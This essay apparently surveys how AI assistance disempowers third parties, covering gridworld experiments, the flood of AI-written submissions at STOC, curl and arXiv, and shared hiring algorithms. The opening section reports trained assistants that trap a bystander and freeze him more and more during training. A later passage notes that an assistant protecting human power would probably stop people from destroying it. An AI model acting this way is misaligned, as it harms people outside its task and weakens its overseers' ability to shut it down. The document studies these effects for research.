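The researchers first designed four grids by hand and gave the assistant different abilities in each. The bystander lost control in all four, in different ways:

- In the first grid the assistant could push and pull boxes next to it. It pushed a box across a narrow hallway, which shut the bystander in, and it never pulled the box back.
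- In the second it could push but not pull, so it could block the way for good. It helped the user less than in the first grid, but the bystander lost about as much.
- In the third it had no body and could move any box from a distance. It couldn't stand in anyone's way, but the boxes it moved still restricted the bystander.
- In the fourth it could also freeze the bystander in place for four steps. It used this power more and more as training went on, although nothing in its objective mentioned him.

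The first grid is the most telling because the bystander's loss did not benefit the user. She would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside and left the box alone, but the assistant had no reason to prefer doing so.

Yang and colleagues also trained assistants on three other objectives, including a count of the squares the user could reach, and the bystander lost control with all of them. They then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the keys and goals. An assistant maximising the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway itself, where the assistant couldn't push the box across. The outcome depended mainly on whether there was a narrow passage that the assistant could close, and little on whether the two people were heading for the same place.

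### When small trade-offs add up to a loss

A revised version of the paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, includes a theorem about this. Call an assistant's action a trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment by some minimum amount and lowers the bystander's by at least δ, counting later effects as well as immediate ones. Let η be how much more the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, added up over a run. Finally, let ε be the most that all the other differences between the two assistants could give back to the bystander. Then

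bystander's loss ≥ η × δ − ε,

and he is disempowered whenever η × δ is greater than ε. For example, if the trained assistant takes three more trade-off actions than the reference, each of which costs the bystander half a bit, he loses 1.5 bits. If everything else it does can give him back at most 1 bit, he ends up at least half a bit worse off. (The full version gives later steps less weight.)

The theorem does little more than restate that there is a net loss when losses outweigh gains, and it doesn't predict when an assistant will learn to make such trades. But it shows that a net loss can occur even when the two people want compatible things and the assistant isn't aiming at the bystander. Closing a passage is one such trade if it leaves the bystander with fewer squares to reach and less empowerment while the user gains. The inequality also suggests three ways for a designer to reduce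 the net loss: the assistant could make fewer trades, make trades that cause smaller losses, or do more to compensate the people who lose by them.

### Four hundred random layouts

Readers may suspect that hand-made grids were chosen because they produced the expected result. For a broader test, Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on five-by-five grids. They varied the assistant's abilities over four levels and had it either maximise the user's empowerment or help her reach a particular goal, as in goal inference. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the combination of abilities and objective.

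Goal inference with the power to freeze the bystander gave 96%, and empowerment maximisation gave 27%, probably because the two objectives reward different things. An assistant steering the user towards one square is not rewarded for the state of the rest of the grid. Freezing the bystander keeps him from wandering into her path and doesn't hinder her unless he is already standing in it, so the assistant often has a small reason to freeze him and rarely a reason not to. An assistant that maximises her empowerment is rewarded for open space around her. It gains most by clearing boxes away, and the bystander can often use the space too. Freezing him helps only if he is near enough to restrict her next few moves.

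The random reference assistant probably contributes to the gap. If it can freeze people, it will sometimes do so by chance, so a trained assistant that seldom freezes anyone may leave the bystander better off than the random one does.

The wider comparison suggests that an assistant serving one person has no incentive to avoid harming others, and that it can harm them more when it knows exactly what that person wants. The first version of the paper gave a narrower explanation. It blamed empowerment as an objective, and the results from the hand-made grids seemed to support that.

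The percentages measure how often the bystander lost, not how much, so a rate of 96% could include many small losses. The layouts are also only partly random. The program that generates them starts the user in a tight spot with boxes around her and places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest route, so she has almost nothing to lose at the start, while he has a clear path. This is a fair model of some situations, such as a robot helping a disabled person in a busy ward, but the rates would probably be lower if the two started out equal.

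### An assistant that counts both people

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the two people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues expected this to fall short, but it worked better than they had predicted. In the 106 versions of the first grid where the bystander had lost empowerment, the joint objective raised his empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the other 48%.

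With the joint objective, the user earned significantly less reward across the 106 layouts than with an assistant that served only her, while the bystander earned more. In one layout that the paper examines in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant, so there the user gave up part of a gain but wasn't harmed. But customers choose and pay for assistants, and one that also helps bystanders may not sell if it is less useful to its owner. The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what each bystander is able to do, which is easy with one bystander in a grid but hard in a crowded place like a railway station.

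A plain sum has another drawback, which is that it treats all bits alike. Suppose the user and the bystander have 1 bit each, and the assistant could give her two more by taking away his only one. The total would rise from 2 to 3, so a joint assistant would do it. Heitzig and Potham propose a total that protects people who have little. They first replace empowerment with a measure of how many different goals a person can attain and how reliably, also in bits. Then they combine the scores of all the people, I₁, I₂ and so on, as

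P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …),

where ξ sets how strongly the total favours the weakest. With ξ at 1, the same trade lowers P from 0 to −0.17, so the assistant would refuse it. In fact, at that setting no gain to the user, however large, could make up for taking the bystander from 1 bit to 0. With ξ at 2, gains to three such people couldn't make up for it either.

Some readers will find this too strict, and Heitzig and Potham admit that it may look extreme. They derive the formula from axioms and work out its consequences in stylised situations, so the formula still needs testing. One awkward consequence is that an assistant that protects people's power would usually let them pause it but would probably prevent them from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help.

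### How far the results carry over

Yang and colleagues mostly compare their trained assistants with a robot that acts at random. A hospital thinking of buying a robot for its nurses would want a different comparison, between patients' situation with the robot and their situation now, without one. Random actions can open a passage as well as block one, so it isn't obvious which way the random baseline biases the results. It also makes the four levels of ability hard to compare, because each trained assistant is measured against a random one with the same powers, and a random assistant that can freeze people is worse for those around it than one that can only push boxes. For most purposes, an assistant that does nothing would be a more useful baseline.

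The bystander is also unusually passive. He takes the shortest path to his goal and never learns that the hallway tends to close, so he doesn't leave early, ask the user to call off her assistant or get an assistant himself. Real people do all of these things, so the simulation may overstate the loss. But they can do them only if they notice what is happening and know whom to ask, and a patient who always finds the lift busy may never connect this with the nurses' robot.

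The method of estimating empowerment is also rough. The program tries each of a person's possible first moves many times, lets everyone, including the assistant, move at random after that, and records where the person ends up. The estimate therefore reflects only the effect of a single chosen move on the person's own position, with little weight given to a route that takes five deliberate steps and none to an ability to affect anything besides that position. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, a 2026 paper, uses a "closed-loop" version of the measure, in which each action may depend on what has happened so far. This version never gives a lower figure than the original, in which the person fixes the whole series of actions in advance, and it would count a bystander's ability to wait for the hallway to clear and then walk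 through.

The score also depends on the number of steps chosen. As Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) explain in *Keep Your Options Open*, the measure reflects only features of the world that a person's actions can reach within that time. A box that blocks a door ten steps away doesn't affect a five-step score.

The worlds are also small. On a grid of 25 squares one box can seal off half the map, and Yang and colleagues say that the effect needs a bottleneck of this kind. Bottlenecks are common outside grids, since a ward has one lift and an office may have one person who reads the letters, but it would take other evidence to show whether assistants close them. There is already some evidence that assistants affect people who don't use them. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants designed for one user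 that came to involve other people, for instance by revealing stored data to someone who shares the account or by drawing sensitive conclusions about a non-user. These are harms, but a breach of privacy doesn't necessarily take away an option.

### From one bystander to many

The four questions from the ten banks help classify the bystander's loss. He can no longer leave the hallway, even though he never used the assistant, and in that respect his loss resembles a structural one. But either the user or the developer could restore the option alone, the user by having the box moved or the developer by changing the objective. Reversing the loss takes a few steps, except in the grid where the assistant can't pull. There is one assistant, one box and one person to complain to. The loss is interactional because it comes from a single identifiable party, even though the bystander never dealt with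 that party.

A loss would be structural only if it came from the combined effect of many assistants, each working for its own user. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report on AI agents that work across organisations, excludes such effects from its scope. It describes them as building up through widespread adoption, without any single failure causing them, while each handover from people to agents looks reasonable and stays under control.

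As with the ten banks, testing one assistant at a time would miss this, and the gap can be measured in bits. For example, a visitor in a hall with sixteen exits to sixteen different places has 4 bits. An assistant that closes one exit takes away 0.09 bits, which hardly anyone would call disempowerment. If fifteen assistants each close a different exit, and an inspector assesses each of them as if the others had left theirs open, she finds fifteen losses of 0.09 bits, or 1.4 bits in all. But the visitor now has one exit and 0 bits, so he has lost all 4, including a full bit when the last closure took him from two exits to one.

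Adding up individual scores also leaves out what people can do only together. If it takes four people to carry a piano upstairs and an assistant keeps freezing one of them, the other three can still walk wherever they like, so their scores don't change, but they can't carry the piano. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could define a group's power by the goals it can attain collectively. Their own formula and the joint objective in the grids use only individual scores.

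The grids also reset after each fifty-step run, with the boxes back in their starting places. A simulation of the loop in Young's account of structure would have to leave the boxes where the last assistant put them.

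## AI-written submissions and the rationing of open channels

The bystander in the gridworld lost control because of a single assistant. People can also lose an option because many others each use AI for something harmless, such as writing a paper, a bug report or a job application. AI makes these easier to write, so people send more of them, but reviewers don't have more time to read them. Eventually the institution limits what people may send or stops relying on written work to judge quality. Either response affects everyone who uses the channel, including people who write without AI.

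Suppose a conference's reviewers have 8,000 hours between them. With 800 submissions, each paper gets 10 hours. An author who submits one more paper takes 45 seconds from each of the others, which nobody would notice, but 865 more papers, for a total of 1,665, cut the time for each to 4.8 hours.

Averages can understate the effect. If checking a proof from beginning to end takes eight hours, a reviewer with only 4.8 hours may not reach the faulty step. The reviewers could check 1,000 papers properly and turn away the other 665, or spread their time evenly and check none properly. An author who worked without AI can still submit, but she may no longer have a real chance of getting an expert to read her whole proof.

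### The theory conference STOC

The reviewing hours in this example are invented, but the paper counts come from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC received about 800 submissions a year in 2025 and 2026. In early November 2026, its public list showed 1,665 submissions for the 2027 conference.

The 99-member programme committee had expected a rise and changed the rules beforehand. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* sets out three worries. The first is that too many papers would leave no room for meaningful discussion of each. Submissions to two other theory conferences had just risen by 50% and 66%, and those to ICLR, a machine learning conference, had tripled to 60,000 in a year. The second is lower quality, since theorists who know STOC's standards usually hold back their weaker papers, but newcomers working with AI may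 not. The third is that AI can now help people solve important open problems that they don't understand. Such authors can't answer basic questions about their talks, and researchers come to the conference to learn from one another.

The committee adopted five rules, which it describes as experiments:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors must give their names, so reviewing is no longer anonymous on their side.
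- All submissions are public. This should discourage unfinished drafts, and it lets reviewers use AI on a paper without breaching confidentiality.
- Every paper needs a video in which an author explains it.
- Authors and reviewers may all use AI, but they should disclose how.

The cap limits volume directly, while the video requirement restores some of the effort that AI removed. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* specify a video of 20 to 30 minutes, with at least one author visible and no AI-generated presenter. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This saves reviewing time and probably catches some authors who don't understand their own results, but it could also exclude a nervous speaker who proved everything herself.

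AI is probably a major cause of the jump in submissions from 800 to 1,665, because the number had been flat for two years and the committee saw similar rises elsewhere. But the list doesn't record how each paper was written, so it can't show how much of the increase is due to AI. The list also predates the 16 November video deadline, and some authors may have withdrawn since. Without the cap, the total would presumably have been higher.

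### Accurate reports can also overwhelm their readers

The experience of curl, a free program for transferring data with many billions of installations, suggests that good submissions can cause congestion as well as bad ones.

From 2019 to January 2026, the curl project paid people who found security flaws in its software. It confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, gives the reasons for ending the payments in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). More than 15% of reports had once described a real vulnerability, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did, and many of the rest described flaws invented by AI. Each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, and some of these people had only about three hours a week for curl.

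Stenberg suspected that the money was attracting careless reporters. AI alone couldn't explain the flood, because comparable projects that also paid bounties saw no meaningful rise over the same year. But the reports kept coming after the money stopped, and they got better. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Hundreds of reports had arrived within a few months, all prepared with some help from AI, and they were typically accurate. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), the team was receiving three or four reports a week in September 2025. In the weekly email of 24 October 2026, Stenberg mentions a spell of about ten a day.

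The reports became harder to handle as they improved. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) told a technical meeting that the team could often dismiss a crude report in minutes, whereas a plausible one takes hours or days to assess. Many reports describe real bugs that are not security problems, and only someone who knows the code well can tell the difference. The team cannot ignore the reports, because some describe real security flaws that would leave users exposed.

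So the team restricted the channel in stages. In July 2026 it accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). From 26 October it asked people to report all but the most serious flaws publicly instead of privately. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg hopes that more people will share the work as a result, but concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit each flaw.

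The team also reduced the number of proposed code changes a contributor may have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI. In January, Stenberg had considered this channel safe because about 200 automatic checks filtered out poor code before anyone had to read it. The checks seem to have delayed the congestion by some months but not prevented it.

### Limits on a preprint server

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators check what comes in. In late 2025 its computer science section stopped considering review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. The section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. The rule is narrow, as 404 Media acknowledged when it corrected an early report, and it doesn't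 apply to papers with new results. But for the papers it covers, authors now need the approval of a journal or conference before they can use a site whose main attraction was that they could post without it.

Since 1 October 2026, a much broader limit has allowed each person to submit only two papers a month, in any field. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Before AI, the speed at which people could write limited how many papers they submitted, so moderators had to restrain only the few who submitted far more than usual.

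Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. If they had kept growing after 2024 at their earlier average of 9.6% a year, arXiv would have received about 24,700 in September 2026. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI, and the timing fits, but submissions were already growing substantially.

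Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on moderators' time, when it should depend on how much science is being done. Even rejected submissions count towards an author's limit of two a month. The criticism of this rule seems fair, since a moderator's mistake can use up half the month's allowance. The wider objection is less convincing as long as arXiv wants people to check submissions. Without a cap, moderators' time would still limit how quickly papers appear, and authors would wait longer.

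Institutions can also respond without rationing. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, prohibited AI-generated text for its 2026 edition. For 2027, it will allow such text if authors disclose it appropriately and take full responsibility for it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that all journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should require detailed disclosure. Disclosure may help reviewers decide where to look most closely, but it doesn't reduce the time it takes to read a paper.

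### When a good cover letter stops helping

A channel can stay open to everyone but become useless if readers no longer believe what they read. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs. Freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal, much like a cover letter.

The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a job attracted 29 applications on average. Afterwards it attracted 63, and the average application was 55% less likely to win the job. AI may not be the only reason, since the share of applications from people who had never won a job on the site also rose, from about 13% to 21%. Whatever the cause, a freelancer who writes each proposal by hand now has about twice as many rivals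 for each job.

Galdin and Silbert had a language model score how well each proposal fitted the job, for example whether the applicant had read the details and understood the goal. Proposals nearly identical to others by the same person got no credit for tailoring. They measured effort by the time between an applicant's first click on the job and the application.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs with bids between $30 and $250. Employers had reason to value tailoring because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the freelancer would finish the job successfully. After ChatGPT, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the freelancing site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended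 to have taken less effort.

The economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling explains why this happens. A signal is informative if sending it is harder for people who lack the quality it is meant to show. An able programmer can quickly see what a job requires and write a proposal that shows it. A weaker one could do the same, but the effort wouldn't be worthwhile. Once AI does the tailoring for both, employers can't tell them apart by their proposals.

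To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market in which each worker chooses a price and how much effort to put into a proposal. That effort produces an imperfect signal of ability, which the employer considers along with the price and visible details such as reputation. The researchers fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT's release, then simulated the same market without proposals. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

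The most able workers lose for two reasons. Their visible details hardly help them, because these account for only about 3% of the differences in ability. Abler workers also tend to have higher costs, so they do badly once workers compete mainly on price. Wages fall by 5%, but employers come out slightly ahead because the lower wages more than make up for the weaker work. If that is right, employers have little financial reason to repair the channel.

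These hiring effects come from a deliberately extreme simulation, which assumes that proposals carry no information. To isolate the effect of losing that signal, it also leaves out the extra applicants. Galdin and Silbert estimated ability from workers' prices and effort, so a good programmer who found proposals hard to write might be rated less able than he was. Some of the workers who gain in the simulation may therefore deserve to be hired more often than their estimated ability suggests.

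### Who gains, and who bears the limits

As that programmer's case shows, AI also opens channels by making writing easier. People with little English, or without a colleague or professional to help them, can now put a case in a form that readers take seriously. STOC's *Call for Papers* lets authors use AI to correct their grammar and clarify their own text without disclosing it. At curl, the same technology that swamped the security team has also brought in new programmers. In his weekly email of 5 December 2026, Stenberg reports that the project will merge code from more people in 2026 than in any earlier year, many of them first-time contributors, and he credits AI with giving them help and confidence.

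Limits on submissions may protect fair reading. Without a cap, someone with fifty AI-written papers would take up as much of the reviewers' time as fifty people with one paper each. Someone who submits one careful paper to STOC probably gets less attention than she did in 2025, but probably more than she would at a 2027 conference with the same surge of AI-written papers and no cap.

AI could also speed up reading. If it halved the time needed to check a proof, 4.8 hours would cover nearly as much checking as ten did before, and the loss in the example would almost vanish. STOC lets reviewers use AI partly for this reason, but it expects them to judge the work themselves. Deciding whether a result matters may be harder to speed up than checking that it is correct.

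Even a sensible limit restricts some people more than others, depending largely on whether they have another way to submit. arXiv counts each paper toward the monthly limit of only the person who submits it, so large collaborations can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out. A team of five can post ten papers a month, while a researcher working alone can post two. When arXiv restricted review and position papers, the Stanford Digital Repository invited Stanford authors to post theirs there instead, which didn't help independent scholars. In July, someone who had found a serious flaw in curl by hand had to wait until August to report it, unless they had a support contract.

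STOC's cap could restrict the students of very productive researchers as well as the researchers themselves. A supervisor who is already an author of five submissions can't be an author of a sixth, so a student who did most of the work on that paper must leave the supervisor out, ask for an exception or wait, even if neither of them used AI. Stenberg rejected another kind of limit, a fee for each report, partly because it would keep out some people who had found real problems.

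The organisers can lift any of these rules, and curl did reopen in August. People can submit again once a rule is lifted, but their work will get a careful reading only if there are more reviewers or faster ways to check it. One author who holds back a paper makes almost no difference to the reviewers' workload.

The loss of trust in cover letters is harder to undo because thousands of employers separately learned to give them less weight, so there is no rule to repeal. An employer who receives 63 applications for one small job also has a reason to screen them with an algorithm.

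## Hiring algorithms shared by many employers

Companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, according to *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. The article also estimates that 90% of American employers use AI to sort or rank applicants, and that most of them depend on the same few vendors. If an applicant fails one employer's screening and the next employer uses the same software, she may fail again for the same reason.

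*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes two forms in an interview with Smith (*Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, 2026). In the strong form, a single algorithm dominates a sector. In the more typical form, vendors build separate algorithms in similar ways from similar data, so the algorithms make similar decisions.

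### From one rejection to many

Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.1%. If they all use the same model and pass mark, anyone who fails at one employer fails at all of them, so 50% of applicants are rejected by all ten, even though no employer has become stricter.

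*Systemic rejection* happens to a person when every decision-maker she applies to turns her down. Some of it happens by chance, and more of it happens where employers are choosy, so the raw rate is hard to interpret. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, therefore divide the observed rate by the rate that independent decisions would produce:

ratio = share of applicants whom all k employers reject ÷ (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ)

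Here r₁ is the share of applicants the first employer rejects, r₂ the share the second rejects, and so on. Chance alone would produce a ratio of 1. A ratio above 1 means the rejections fall on the same people more often than chance would explain.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses an example to explain why each employer's error rate is not enough to show how many people are rejected everywhere. Three companies are hiring from ten excellent candidates, and each wrongly rejects two of them. If all three reject the same two, 20% of the candidates have no offer. If the companies' errors were independent, the expected share would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so the ratio of the actual share to the expected share is 25. If each company rejects a different two, every candidate has at least one offer and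 the ratio is 0. Every company's error rate is 20% in both cases. Toups and colleagues concentrate on people with no offers because a first offer usually improves someone's life much more than a second.

A high ratio does not prove that employers share software. Suppose that half of the applicants are strong and have an 80% chance of passing at each employer, while the other half are weak and have a 20% chance. The ten employers reject half of all applicants on average, and each decides independently.

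| How ten employers decide | Applicants whom all ten reject | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Every applicant has a 50% chance at each employer | 0.1% | 1 |
| Half of applicants have an 80% chance at each, half have a 20% chance | 5.4% | 55 |
| All ten employers use one model | 50% | 512 |

The ratio in the middle row comes entirely from differences between applicants that all the employers can see. Toups and colleagues knew this when they chose independence as their baseline, but they did not want the measure to depend on anyone's view of which cases are hard. They also compared AI models with dermatologists on the same skin images and found that the doctors were more likely than the models to all be right or all be wrong about an image.

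Sharing data or models does not always make systems' failures overlap more. In the 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues trained models on American census records to predict outcomes such as employment and health insurance. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different records from the same population, despite nearly equal accuracy. But when they built image classifiers on top of one large shared model, the classifiers had fewer failures in common than those trained from scratch. They suspect that the large model's much broader training data kept the classifiers from learning the quirks of one small dataset.

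### The pymetrics data

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, were the first to look for systemic rejection in records from a hiring system in use. The vendor, pymetrics, gave them 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people, made between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Most of the employers were large companies, in industries from finance to warehousing. Their contract let pymetrics remove confidential company information but not veto the findings.

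Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games, which are supposed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job from those of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of applications.

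In this study, "rejection" means that pymetrics did not recommend the applicant. The researchers couldn't see what employers did next, but they think employers very likely dropped these applicants, because each position attracted 2,404 applications on average.

Shared models and shared game results link one employer's decision to another's. The researchers found 42 models that screened applicants at more than one company, and 142 pairs of employers with at least one model in common. That is only about 1% of all possible pairs, and very few applicants were screened by the same model twice. The game results are the more important link. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics stores the results and reuses them for any application within 330 days. If someone plays badly one evening in March, every pymetrics employer they apply to until the following February will therefore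 receive an assessment based on those results. Two employers' scores will be the same only if they share a model, because different models weigh the same results differently, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, describes the reuse as getting the same score twice.

Of the people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% received no recommendation from pymetrics. If every position had rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, compared with less than 0.02% by the same rough calculation. The researchers used a more careful baseline, which takes into account each position's own rejection rate, and the share of applicants who received no recommendation was above it for every number of applications.

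The 4% figure, which has drawn the most attention, represents about 21 people, because only 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions. Given sampling error, the true figure could be perhaps 2.5% or 6%, which is still far above chance. The 10% figure is more reliable because 35,712 people made four applications. A harder problem is that people who get a job stop looking, so those whom employers keep turning down may be overrepresented among people with ten applications.

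The study also covers only part of anyone's job search. About 84% of the applicants appear in the data only once, and the study doesn't record where else they applied. A person whom pymetrics recommended for none of four positions may have found work at a company that reads CVs. The researchers observed exclusion from the employers who use one vendor. That would amount to exclusion from a market only where the vendor screens for most of the jobs someone could take.

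### How many applications would be enough

The researchers ran a simulation to find out whether these applicants had simply applied for the wrong jobs. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run 495 of its models on each, including models for jobs the person had never applied for. This worked for 939 applicants. Each of them would have been recommended by at least 52 models, although many had received no recommendation at all in reality.

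People apply for only some jobs, so the researchers then limited each applicant to models that had assessed at least one of the same people as the models the applicant had actually faced. Their theory was that these jobs might also suit the applicant. This left an average of 145 models per applicant. The researchers drew models at random from each person's set and calculated the share of people who failed with all of them. That share fell below 0.1% only after 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

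Individual applicants can differ greatly from these averages. An applicant whom 58% of models would recommend needs about 8 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendations below 0.1%. The least successful person in the sample, whom 11% would recommend, needs about 60 if he applies at random across all 495 models. Since 0.1% of 939 is less than one person, the figure of 25 depends on a few applicants like him. It also counts only recommendations, which merely put an application in front of a recruiter.

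The simulation uses a random sample, so its results aren't skewed by unsuccessful people applying more often. But it can't show whether the models' rejections are correct. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted success, and Sarah Bana, a co-author, told Smith that the paper contains no causal evidence. The records don't distinguish a weak applicant whom twenty competent recruiters would turn down from a good one who plays the games in an unusual way.

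### The comparison with 83,000 fictitious applications

For comparison with hiring that did not go through a single vendor, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. The results were close to what would be expected if the companies had made their decisions independently. Among invented applicants with 12 applications, 3.7% would be expected to hear from no one, and 4.7% did. Among those with 18 applications, the expected figure was 0.7% and the actual figure was 0.6%.

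They infer from this that excess rejection may be a distinctive feature of centralised screening. That inference is weaker than it looks, because Kline and his colleagues wanted to measure discrimination and so made the résumés about equally appealing apart from traits such as race, sex and age. Real applicants vary far more in their appeal to employers, and the middle row of the table shows that such differences can produce a high ratio without any shared software. The lack of such differences might explain why the results for the fictitious applications were so close to independent. Some of the 108 companies probably also used screening algorithms, from a variety of vendors.

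The experiment also shows that even when the ratio is low, independent employers can leave many applicants with no offers of interest if each employer is selective enough. With four applications, 28.9% of the invented applicants heard from nobody, almost three times the 10% in the pymetrics data. The two rates don't measure the same thing, because a callback is harder to get than a pymetrics recommendation.

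### Racial disparities that pooled figures hide

Shared screening could also turn away the same groups at many employers. American guidelines treat a selection method as suspect if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group and the difference is statistically significant. When pymetrics' own researchers pooled all the company's applications, no racial group fell below the four-fifths threshold. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result with pooled data.

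They then examined each position separately, as the guidelines intend. About 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. The figures for Asian applicants were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. Pooling positions can hide adverse impact because disparities in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a vendor recommends 80 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for a warehouse job, but 20 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for a finance job. The pooled rate is 50% for both groups, even though Black applicants for the finance job are less than half as likely to be recommended as white applicants.

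The games use no names or photographs, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model. Bana guesses that some of the behaviour the games record varies with race, and that models trained on a company's current staff reproduce the makeup of that staff. The data can't confirm either explanation. They are also incomplete, since about 60% of applicants did not state their race.

The study has no baseline, such as the same employers hiring without pymetrics, so it does not establish the claim in Stanford HAI's summary that the tools increase racial bias. In the experiment with invented applicants, about 7% of positions showed discrimination against people with distinctively Black names. The two percentages come from different methods, but they give no reason to assume that hiring was fair before employers adopted the games.

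### Different models that reject the same people

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation to test whether using many vendors would avoid the problems that a shared vendor may cause. It studies language models, which employers can use to score résumés. Twenty models from five companies rated 60 real résumés against 30 real job descriptions. Simulated firms, all hiring for the same job, then each interviewed the quarter of applicants that their model rated highest.

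If every firm uses the same model to choose a quarter of applicants to interview, the other 75% get no interview, however many firms there are. If each of 20 firms chooses its quarter at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) get no interview from any firm. When each of the 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants still got no interview. Using different models therefore removed most of the exclusion but left more than sixty times as much as random selection would.

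Kim and colleagues say some of that 20% may be deserved, because a few résumés may suit the job badly. Part of it probably isn't, since the models also tend to make the same mistakes. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same one of the three wrong answers 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. The models in the hiring simulation date from 2024 or earlier. If errors continue to be more alike among better models, wrongly rejected applicants will gain less from applying to employers that use a different vendor.

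### The same number of jobs, for different people

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that any of this makes monoculture exclusionary. They consider an extreme case in which algorithms do all the hiring, because if that is harmless, milder forms probably are too. Suppose two firms have one vacancy each, and their shared algorithm ranks Ann first, Ben second and Cara third. The first firm hires Ann, so the second hires Ben, although the first had passed him over. Rejection by one firm therefore doesn't mean rejection by all, and one person goes without a job, as would happen if the firms used different algorithms.

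The calculation with ten employers gives a different result because it assumes a fixed pass mark. If firms hire everyone above the mark, they hire more people when they use separate algorithms, but only because the example implicitly includes more jobs. Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to expect separate algorithms to create jobs.

Hedden and Raghavan are probably right about the total number of jobs. No study here found that shared algorithms raise unemployment. The pymetrics models recommended 58% of applications, many more than the employers could have hired, so the pass mark can't have left many vacancies empty. Hedden and Raghavan concede that real markets are messier than their model, because firms advertise at different times and a search can fail when firms all pursue the same candidates.

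Applicants can even benefit when employers share a hiring algorithm. Kim and colleagues ran a second simulation in which 30 firms hired one person each from 60 applicants. When all the firms used one model, the people who got jobs were more likely to get them at a firm they preferred, because the favourites had many offers to choose from. Applying widely also mattered less, which helps people who lack the time to do it. An applicant who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as one who sent a single application, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

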